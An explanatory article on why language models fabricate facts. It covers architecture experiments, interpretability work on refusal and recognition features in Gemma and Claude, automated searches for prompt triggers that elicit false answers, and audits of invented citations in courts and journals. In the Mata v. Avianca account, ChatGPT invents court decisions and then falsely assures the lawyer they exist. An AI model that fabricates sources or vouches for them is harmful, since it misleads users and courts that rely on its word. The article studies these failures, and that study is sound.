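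No altered version was as faithful as the original before tuning, so the control doesn't show that adding recurrence to a good transformer makes it more faithful. Both 50% versions also lost about nine points of factuality, although they kept Llama's feed-forward layers, where earlier studies located much of a transformer's factual knowledge. Either the original attention layers helped retrieve those facts, or the retraining was too short to restore them.

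### Planted falsehoods

Sadi and colleagues ran a more direct test with the matched 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and Mamba models. They gave both models 200 SimpleQA questions and counted wrong answers and abstentions separately. Each model got three questions right. Pythia answered 187 wrongly and Mamba 195, and the few remaining replies were abstentions or unusable text. The difference in wrong answers could easily be due to chance. Both models fabricated answers almost every time, but they got so few questions right that the test could have missed a modest effect of architecture on recall.

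The researchers then planted false statements about 111 familiar facts, such as the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, in texts of 9 or 31 lines. They tested each falsehood at both lengths and in three positions (beginning, middle and end), for a total of 666 items. They used two worked examples to tell the models to answer only from the text. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia repeated the falsehood on 650 items and its Mamba counterpart on 566. At 1.4 billion parameters, Pythia repeated it on 648 and Mamba on 186.

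When the text stated a true fact that the larger Mamba hadn't known, the model answered correctly in seven of eight cases, so Mamba's resistance wasn't just a failure to use the text. The gap between Mamba and Pythia also remained among facts both models knew. In the 31-line texts, the larger Mamba kept to the true answer 22% of the time and Pythia 4%. The effect varied a lot between Mamba models but didn't follow model size, so something besides the basic design must matter too.

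In this test, Pythia was more faithful to the text and Mamba was more factual. This is the reverse of what Huang and colleagues concluded about recurrent models in general, but it agrees with their MemoTrap scores for the same model families. Pythia's behaviour would suit a user who wants an accurate summary of a novel, while Mamba's would suit one whose search tool has returned a false page. Neither behaviour is fabrication, because the false answer was already in the text.

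Attention-based and recurrent models both generate text from left to right, so an early mistake becomes part of the text that shapes the rest of the answer. Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which one of three instruction-tuned models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they corrected that fact and let the model continue, the share of answers with further errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

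Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. When asked for the fact separately, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. They therefore lacked the fact, generated a false one and added details that depended on it. With easier questions, researchers had found that models contradicted facts they could give correctly when asked separately, in order to stay consistent.

### Newer hybrids and proved limits

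Merrill and colleagues provide the best large-scale comparison. They trained Olmo Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter model, on up to 6 trillion tokens. Three quarters of its layers are recurrent and the rest use attention, but they otherwise kept its design and training as close as possible to those of the attention-based Olmo 3.

The hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on PopQA at every stage of fine-tuning: 25.1 against 20.8 after training on long reasoning examples, 16.8 against 16.5 after instruction tuning, and 21.0 against 20.7 after preference training. The reasoning examples differed slightly between the models, so the first gap may not be due to architecture. Still, these results contradict the idea that recurrent layers in general prevent a model from learning rare facts. The scores only measure accuracy, so the hybrid may still invent answers as often as Olmo 3 when it hasn't learned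 the fact.

Purely recurrent models struggle with long texts. On RULER, which tests the use of long texts, FalconMamba scored 68.2 at about 4,000 tokens and 4.7 at 32,000, while Olmo 3 scored 94.9 and 78.3. Olmo Hybrid, which can still look back through its attention layers, scored 92.7 and 86.4. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) also found hybrids better at predicting words that depend on a role or attribute introduced earlier in the text. These improvements should reduce faithfulness errors, such as giving Ben's city as Ana's.

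Both designs have theoretical limits. A recurrent state of b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible values, so a purely recurrent model can't reproduce every text that takes more than b bits to specify. But one recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid holds about 553,000 16-bit numbers, or 8.8 million bits, while a text of 32,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 needs only about 530,000 bits. Capacity is therefore not the only obstacle. A model also has to learn what to keep and how to retrieve it.

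The proved limits of transformers concern computations with many dependent steps, such as tracking an object's position through a long series of swaps. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids of attention and recurrent layers can solve some problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Their limit for attention relies on an unproven conjecture about computational complexity, but *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves separate limits without relying on one.

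A transformer that can't track the swaps may still name a cup with complete confidence. This error comes from poor fit, as do the trigram model's wrong pronouns. A better architecture or writing out the intermediate steps could prevent it, but neither would supply a birthday missing from the training data.

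## Looking inside a model as it invents an answer

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed a model's training or design and then looked at its answers. Researchers can also record a model's activations while it answers, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. This helps explain why a model sometimes declines to answer a question about an unfamiliar person and sometimes makes up an answer.

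### Finding features and turning them up

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites them in a more readable form. It approximates the list of activations at one point in the model, x, as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a strength a:

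x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty for every strength that isn't zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Unlike a linear probe, an autoencoder needs no marked answers. Researchers work out afterwards what a direction stands for by reading the passages where it is active. If it is active mostly on the names of cities, they call it a city feature.

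A feature could be active while a model invents an answer without contributing to it. To test for an effect, researchers "steer" the model by adding α × d to its activations as it generates text, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the push. If this changes the answer and an equal push along random features doesn't, the feature probably influences the answer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma

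In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Google's open Gemma 2 models. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the models for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped all other names.

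For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. They then chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four types of name. These features were in the model's middle layers. The top "known" feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top "unknown" feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

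These features are imperfect. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models could hardly have read about, the "unknown" feature was active for 53% of titles in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, 55% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features simply track how predictable the text is, since a famous title is easier to predict word by word than an obscure one. They found almost no correlation between the features and token probabilities on ordinary web text.

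They then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown names. It refused some of them without steering. Turning up the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of name, and also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the feature's direction, refusals fell sharply.

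Turning up the "known" feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer. For example, the unmodified model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but the steered model made up an answer.

The effect of steering depends on its strength. Without steering, Gemma gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it had no information about. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to personal details. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, although all the players in the dataset were basketball players. At 900, it changed his surname to Barnhart.

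The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before fine-tuning, yet their features changed what the chat model did, so fine-tuning seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed. This may be why the "I don't know" labels in the experiments by Kang and colleagues also changed replies to unfamiliar questions outside the training set. If a base model already has a signal for unfamiliar names, fine-tuning only has to teach it how to respond when that signal is present.

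The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Some attention heads in later layers carry attributes from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads give more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and turning up the "unknown" feature lowered this weight even for known names. Steering may therefore make recall fail as well as trigger an apology.

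Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error when a chat model answered questions instead of refusing. In an older Gemma model, they found a feature that is active on text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The model's activations therefore contained some information about likely errors even when the model didn't refuse to answer.

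### A default refusal in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of neurons. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthen or weaken others and drew the result as an "attribution graph". The graph describes the replacement model, so they checked it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

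If the prompt is plain text without the chat format, Claude completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It has no information about Batkin, and the name of a sport is the likeliest continuation. When a user asks the same thing in a chat, Claude apologizes and replies that it can't find a record of him. Fine-tuning has evidently added something that blocks the guess. The graphs suggest how it works for three kinds of name:

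- **An unfamiliar name.** The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently for any question a user asks. "Michael Batkin" also activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen them. Other features, activated by the mention of sport, push towards naming one, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them and Claude apologizes.
- **A familiar name with a known fact.** When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate others that stand for known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball".
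- **A familiar name with a missing fact.** When a user asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the features for known names and answers are active again, though more weakly than for Jordan. They still suppress the refusal. Claude then names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write.

In this account, Claude fabricates when recognition of a name switches off a refusal that should have stayed on. The refusal can stay on when the name is obscure. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher on the Anthropic team, Claude answered that it couldn't name one with confidence, and the graph showed features for unfamiliar names. If the account is right, Claude should invent answers most often about people whose names it has often seen but about whom it has learned few facts. The Karpathy question is only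 one example, and Claude may have read about his real papers and failed to retrieve them.

Changing the features in Claude mostly gave the expected results. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known" features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down for Jordan sometimes made Claude answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport, and turning them down far enough for Karpathy made it refuse to answer. However, turning up the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. The interesting effects also generally required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

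The researchers estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model computes. The replacement model doesn't fully reproduce Claude's activations, and the researchers can't interpret the difference. It also copies Claude's attention weights without explaining them. This matters for fabrication because recognition features changed attention in Gemma, and a graph that treats attention as fixed would miss such an effect.

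### Relations that follow a simple rule

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* finds that whether a model refuses a question about an invented subject depends on the relation in the question as well as on whether the model recognizes the name. Some relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country, are nearly linear inside a model, which means that one fixed calculation turns the activations for almost any subject into something close to the activations for the right answer.

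To measure this, the researchers take real pairs and record the activations for the subject, s, in a middle layer and for the answer, o, in a late one. Using three quarters of the pairs, they fit a matrix W and a constant b for the rule

ô = Ws + b.

They then test the rule on the remaining pairs:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)].

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose s is (1, 0), the right answer o is (0, 1) and the rule predicts (0.6, 0.8). The cosine with o rises from 0 for s to 0.8 for the prediction, so this pair contributes 0.8. In the paper's examples, the score is 0.94 for a landmark and its country and 0.92 for a star and its constellation, but 0.69 for a person and their father and 0.62 for a company and its chief executive.

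The researchers compared these scores with how often each model gave a specific answer about an invented subject, across 15 relations. Their main instruction told the models to reply with a single short phrase. They also tested the models without that instruction, and with one telling them to answer only if they knew.

| Model | Correlation of linearity with invention | Invention rate: "short phrase" | Invention rate: no instruction | Invention rate: "only if you know" |
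|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

Without an instruction, the correlation held in three models. Llama invented too few answers for a meaningful test.

According to the paper, a linear rule produces a plausible answer for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. When a model is asked which constellation an invented star belongs to, the rule gives a real one such as Scorpius, just as it would for a real star, so the model has little to indicate that a fact is missing. No such rule gives a person's father, so the model must have stored that fact. If it hasn't, it produces an answer less easily and is more likely to refuse.

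Results on real subjects fit this explanation. The models' wrong answers were more often of the right kind for more linear relations (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For example, one model named Nike, a company but the wrong one, as the maker of a piece of camera equipment. The models answered questions about less linear relations less often, but when they did, they were more likely to make up the answer itself. One said the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father was Salomon Menuhin, a name that no publicly known person has.

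When the models did answer, they were also more accurate on linear relations. A general rule may therefore help models answer questions about real subjects but mislead them about invented ones, as in Huang and colleagues' example of Raul.

A simpler explanation is that relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a landmark is on, may be both easier to fit with a linear rule and easier to guess than relations with many, such as a father's name. The researchers tried six ways of adjusting for the range of answers in real data, and linearity remained a statistically significant predictor of invention in five. It was not significant (p = 0.09) when they adjusted for the effective number of answers, which gives rare answers less weight. Adding linearity then raised the share of variation explained only from 61% to 65%. With just 15 relations, the two explanations are hard to separate,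 and the researchers claim only a correlation.

The same results show that the refusal found in Claude isn't equally strong in every model. Claude apologized about Batkin even when asked for a one-word answer, while a similar request for brevity led Qwen to invent answers for 87% of the subjects. Fine-tuning appears to strengthen refusal, since the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 34% of the questions and the chat version refused about 80%.

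Telling the models to answer only if they knew the answer nearly eliminated invented answers. But the researchers tested this instruction only on questions about made-up subjects, so the result doesn't show how many questions about real subjects the models would also have refused.

### Words that set off an invention

A refusal circuit can explain why a model answers at all, but not why it gives one false answer instead of another. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for the cause in the prompt. They search for a "subsequence", a set of tokens that appear in a certain order but not necessarily side by side, that sets off a particular invention. They define the strength of the association as

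Ψ = ln [P(invention when the trigger is present) / P(invention overall)].

If a false answer appears in 2% of all outputs but in 40% of those where the prompt contains the trigger, Ψ is ln(40/2), about 3.0. If the triggers act independently, their Ψ values add up, and the model tends to give the false answer when its total is higher than the true answer's. If the difference is large, the model should make the same confident error every time. When the totals are about equal, or nothing in the prompt is strongly linked to either answer, the result depends on random token sampling.

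In one example, the open model Olmo-7B had to name a successful singer born in New York, and the text already contained the first letters of the name, "El". The right answer was Elvis Crespo, but the model continued with Elton John, who is British. Adding a sentence saying that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely, because John composed songs for the film.

To find a trigger automatically, the program replaces random tokens in the original prompt with similar ones. It does this 512 times and records when the same invented answer reappears. It then builds the trigger one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each step. For the final test, the researchers keep only the trigger and fill the rest of the prompt with other text, including random tokens.

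When the trigger made up half of the prompt, the invention reappeared in 46.5% of tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% on Olmo-7B. Tokens chosen by the best existing method brought it back in 19.8% of tests on Llama and 27.5% on Olmo. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it searches directly for triggers that work in many prompts, while older methods rate the importance of each token within a single prompt. Success also varied a lot by subject, ranging for Llama from 19% on questions with false premises to 87% on a set of numerical questions.

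In one case, the researchers gave GPT-4o a link to a research paper and asked for a summary, without a search tool. It described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper at a different address. Pieces of the link triggered this answer, including the digits "141", which also begin the Adam paper's number. When the researchers replaced the rest of the prompt with random tokens, or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o still named Adam. The association is spurious because those digits come from a paper's date and don't identify the paper.

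Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could check where the associations came from. They measured what share of the training documents containing a trigger also contained the invented answer. Triggers with a higher share reproduced the invented answer more often, with a correlation of 0.72. This fits the earlier experiments on uneven training data, but here the associations come from ordinary text instead of planted examples. They also prove that a transformer can store such combinations of tokens, though this doesn't establish that trained models work that way.

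### What steering shows about cause

Steering is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researcher changes one thing and observes the result. But the changes in these experiments were large. In their main tests on Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues added a steering vector about twice as long as the original activation vector. If the two vectors are at right angles, the cosine between the old and new activations is 1/√5, or about 0.45. This may put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. Such a test shows what a feature can do when strongly amplified, which may differ from what it does at its usual level.

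They also steered with ten random features to help rule out the possibility that any disturbance to the model would have the same effect. Removing the "unknown" direction is stronger evidence because it adds nothing artificial to the activations. Refusals in the smaller Gemma fell sharply after the removal, so the direction seems to be part of how that model normally refuses.

The evidence is weaker for invention than for refusal. Turning up the "known" feature lowered refusals only slightly in the smaller Gemma and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. It made Claude invent answers to the questions about Batkin and Batson, but those inventions were artificial, since Claude normally declines both questions. The Karpathy answer is the only spontaneous fabrication that Lindsey and colleagues trace through this circuit. It shows that false recognition of an answer can lead to an invention, but not how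 many of a chatbot's inventions start this way.

The general pattern also appears in larger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't disclosed, has features for known and unknown names much like Gemma's. The correlation between linearity and invention was 0.90 in a 24-billion-parameter model and 0.58 in both a 123-billion-parameter model and Llama-3.1-8B. The triggers that Sun and colleagues found worked at least as well on the 70-billion-parameter model as on the much smaller Olmo.

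The size of an effect carries over less well between models. Steering changed refusals less in the larger Gemma and in Llama than in the smaller Gemma. The choice of feature may partly explain this. In the larger Gemma, the top "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, but the second-ranked feature did so in nine of ten. A weak result therefore does not necessarily mean that the larger model lacks the mechanism.

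Other researchers can repeat the experiments on Gemma and Llama, whose weights are public, but not those on Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. The models in these studies date from early 2025 or before, and they answered directly. Many newer models write out long reasoning first, which gives them more chances to recall a fact, detect that they lack one, or build on a false one.

A single sentence in the prompt nearly stopped fabrication in the linearity experiments, while an instruction to guess made GPT-5-mini almost never abstain on SimpleQA. The studies of Gemma and Claude also don't trace how such instructions act on the features that produce a refusal.

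## Fabrication in use, and why readers believe it

Whether a chatbot's fabrication does harm at work depends on whether the user, or someone after them, checks it. Courts and scholarly journals provide the best public record of such cases, because both require exact references that anyone can look up.

### An injured knee and six invented decisions

Judge P. Kevin Castel gave an unusually full account of one such case in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such injuries. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research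 service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine".

He first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline. Its reply supported that position but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT supplied them. He worded each of these later requests as if such cases existed.

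A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases cited in it. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of them. When the court ordered copies, LoDuca filed excerpts Schwartz had compiled, which included text ChatGPT had made up. By then Schwartz had looked for one of the decisions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and failed to find it, but he testified that he had thought it might be unpublished. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case existed and was in the main legal databases. His accounts of when and why he asked contradicted each other.

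The lawyers eventually admitted that six of the decisions did not exist. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author. Several human failures had let the model's invented cases reach the court and stay there, and Castel put much of the blame on what the lawyers did after Avianca's warning. He remarked that the record would look quite different if they had owned up then.

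### One citation, piece by piece

The best known of the six decisions looked like this:

Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

An American lawyer reads this as the names of the parties, volume 925 and page 1339 of the Federal Reporter's third series, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. Castel checked the citation and the opinion that came with it against real court records. The table sorts his findings.

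| Piece | What fits the usual pattern | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | A passenger sues an airline | The court's clerk found no party called Varghese since electronic filing began in 2010 |
| Volume, page, year | Volume 925 exists and contains decisions from 2019 | The citation leads to J.D. v. Azar, a case from another court |
| Docket number 18-13694 | The form is right, and 2018 is a plausible filing year | The number belongs to a case against the US Attorney General |
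| Judges | All three are real appeals judges, and two sit on the Eleventh Circuit | The third belongs to the Fifth Circuit, and the panel never issued this decision |
| Legal setting | The treaty and the section of the bankruptcy code are real | The legal analysis is "gibberish" |

A model can learn nearly everything in the middle column from other opinions. For example, volume numbers rise with the years, and appeals panels normally have three judges. But no rule connects a case's name to its page number. The model apparently filled each slot with the kind of detail that usually appears there.

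Two citations in the fake opinion seem to mix real associations with errors. Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines is a real Supreme Court case published at 516 U.S. 217, but the fake opinion places it at 516 F.3d 1237. In re BDC 56 LLC is a real decision published at 330 F.3d 111, but the opinion places it at 330 B.R. 466, in a series for bankruptcy cases. Both citations have the right volume number but the wrong series. The model may have linked each case name to a volume number but not to a series, although two examples can't rule out coincidence.

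Other citations had the correct name, volume and page but didn't support the argument. A reader who looked up only Begier v. I.R.S. would have found a real Supreme Court decision at the volume and page the opinion gave.

Schwartz later said the cases had seemed reliable to him because they had captions, judges from the right courts, detailed facts and legal analysis that sounded authentic. He had an obvious motive for making the fakes sound convincing, and Castel rejected parts of his story, but the list still fairly describes what a reader sees in the citation at a glance. Legal citations also sound certain because they have no usual way to express doubt. A lawyer who half remembers a case will probably leave a gap for the page number, while a model prints a complete citation.

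The text of the opinion was much less convincing. It begins with Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes an Anish Varghese who was refused boarding on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy changes from one legal procedure to another without explanation. Castel thought the opening passages alone should have shown it was fake. ChatGPT wrote the opinion in early 2023, and newer models write more coherent text, so readers today can't rely on such errors to spot a fabrication.

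### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, the latter according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

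The database had 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and told Robert he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the decline may disappear as late entries arrive. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, recorded a total of 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, 150 more than about six weeks earlier. Since only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier periods. The type of error also seems to be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes. A false quotation from a real case is harder to catch because a search for the case succeeds.

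Turning the count into a rate is difficult. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to law firms, divides roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023 by about 955 cases with documented hallucinations and gets one in 41,000. This isn't the chance that a chatbot will invent a precedent, because most of those 40 million cases presumably involved no AI research. If lawyers or litigants had used AI for research in 1% of them, the rate among those would be about one in 420. Nobody knows the actual share, and Clio concedes that opposing lawyers and courts both miss some false citations.

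It is also hard to tell from the database which tools fabricate most often. By Vaquill's count, 587 of the 1,492 US entries involved lawyers and 885 involved people who represented themselves. Of the entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified".

Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court order in Mississippi that contained a nonexistent precedent, invented excerpts of legislation and declarations by fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool. An appeals court took the case away from the judge in October 2026.

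### Invented references in scholarly papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives, where authors post work without waiting for peer review, and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles. They searched for each cited title in two large indexes and then in Google Scholar. Titles can go unmatched for ordinary reasons, such as formatting errors or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers took the share of unmatched references before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the increase above it.

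By August 2025, the estimated share of hallucinated references was 0.39% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 1.91% on SSRN (social science, law and the humanities) and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections together would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

Most affected papers contained only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with 50% or more rose by only 0.1 points. This makes spot checks unreliable. If 2 of a paper's 50 references are invented, a reader who checks five at random has an 81% chance of picking only real ones.

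Invented references were less likely than real ones to name an identifiable researcher. When they did, that researcher had on average 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. This resembles the bias toward common facts in the training experiments. It also makes a false reference more believable, because readers recognize the name.

The method can't identify individual fabrications, and anything else that made titles harder to find after 2022 would inflate the estimate. The method also misses references that combine a real title with false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found one in computing education research. The title and venue were real, and the listed authors were all prominent in the field, but none of them had written the paper.

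A second large audit found far fewer fabrications. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. PubMed Central papers in the other audit averaged 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% works out at one hallucinated reference for every seven papers. Both audits found a steep rise, but their rates differ by a factor of well over ten, which the slight differences in units and dates hardly explain. Topaz and colleagues verified only references that had a standard identifier, so they would have missed fabricated references without one.

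Expert review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimate that 85% of the hallucinated references remained. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero, a company that sells detection tools, found in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Even specialists in language technology publish such references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from the field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025. However, reviewers seldom look up every reference, so many probably never considered whether these works existed.

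### How people judge a model's answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, measured how much people believe a model's answers. They showed participants factual questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with how often the answers were right and with the probability that the model had assigned to each answer.

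When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than a program using the models' probabilities would have been, so the explanations evidently left out information that the models had. Longer explanations raised people's estimates further without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

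The length result is especially relevant to fabrication because a model can add detail to a false answer as easily as to a true one. But the participants judged answers to multiple-choice and short factual questions, and it is easier to be sceptical of those than of a legal brief read under deadline. The researchers also asked them to consider whether each answer was right, which Schwartz and LoDuca failed to do unprompted.

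In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) suggest that this trust arises because fluent text invites fast, intuitive acceptance, and readers then mistake agreement with their own views for confirmation. Schwartz's first exchange with ChatGPT fits this description, since he asked for an argument and got one. But the paper reports no experiment on readers, and its main evidence is an interpretation of one published conversation between an engineer and a chatbot.

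### Credit for the model's work

Users may also misjudge themselves. In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) use the title phrase for the mistake of treating work done with a model's help as proof of one's own ability. For example, someone who produces fluent letters in a language they can't read may come to think they know the language. This can happen even if every sentence is correct, so it is a separate problem from hallucination. It could make hallucination more harmful, though, since a person who overrates their grasp of a subject sees less reason to check the model's output.

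Kim and colleagues propose several causes. Repeated exchanges blur who contributed what, polished text feels like skilled work, users get less practice at the task, and they can't see how the model produced its output. The paper proposes a framework and presents no new data. It describes its observations as conceptual patterns and leaves controlled tests to later research.

One such test would have two groups do the same tasks, one with a model and one without. Everyone would then predict how they would score on a similar test without help, and take it. If the group that had used the model overestimated its score by more, that would support the hypothesis. Existing data from actual use don't settle the question. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited nonexistent works had previously published less than comparable authors and then increased their output faster, but they did not report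 how these authors rated their own expertise.

### Whether "hallucination" is the wrong word

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object to calling these errors hallucinations, because hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there and a language model doesn't perceive anything. They prefer to call the errors bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike lying, bullshitting doesn't require the speaker to keep track of the truth.

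"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that the case for the hard kind depends on whether it makes sense to attribute intentions to the model.

This account fits next-token prediction well and explains why the true and false citations in the Varghese opinion have the same tone. Schwartz reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, writing in his statement to the court that it had responded "without regard for the truth".

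The claim of indifference is harder to defend for models that carry some information about what they have learned, as the features for familiar names in Gemma and Claude and GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA suggest. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a model can carry information about the truth without caring about it, just as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature although the thermometer has no concern for accuracy. The disagreement depends on what "indifference" means. Signals inside the network don't refute the claim if indifference is the absence of an attitude. If it means that the output would be the same whether or not the model had learned the relevant facts, the claim is false for many questions and close to true for others, such as requests for more cases on a point with no precedents.

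The term "bullshit" also has a practical drawback. If it describes how a model produces text, it applies to correct answers as well as false ones. Someone who wants to know whether page 1339 is real needs a word that distinguishes inventions from facts, and "fabrication" does this without implying that the model perceives or intends anything.

### When a stated doubt helps

If a model has some information about its likely errors, its wording could convey this to readers. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by having models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation sounded surer. When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the probability the model gave its answer, people overestimated accuracy less and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

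In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to such hedges. The 404 participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

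Hedging can also lead readers to reject correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and hedges on 40, and a reader ignores every hedged answer. The table compares hedges that tend to fall on wrong answers with hedges placed at random.

| Hedging | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| On 25 wrong and 15 right answers | 55 | 5 | 15 |
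| At random | 42 | 18 | 28 |

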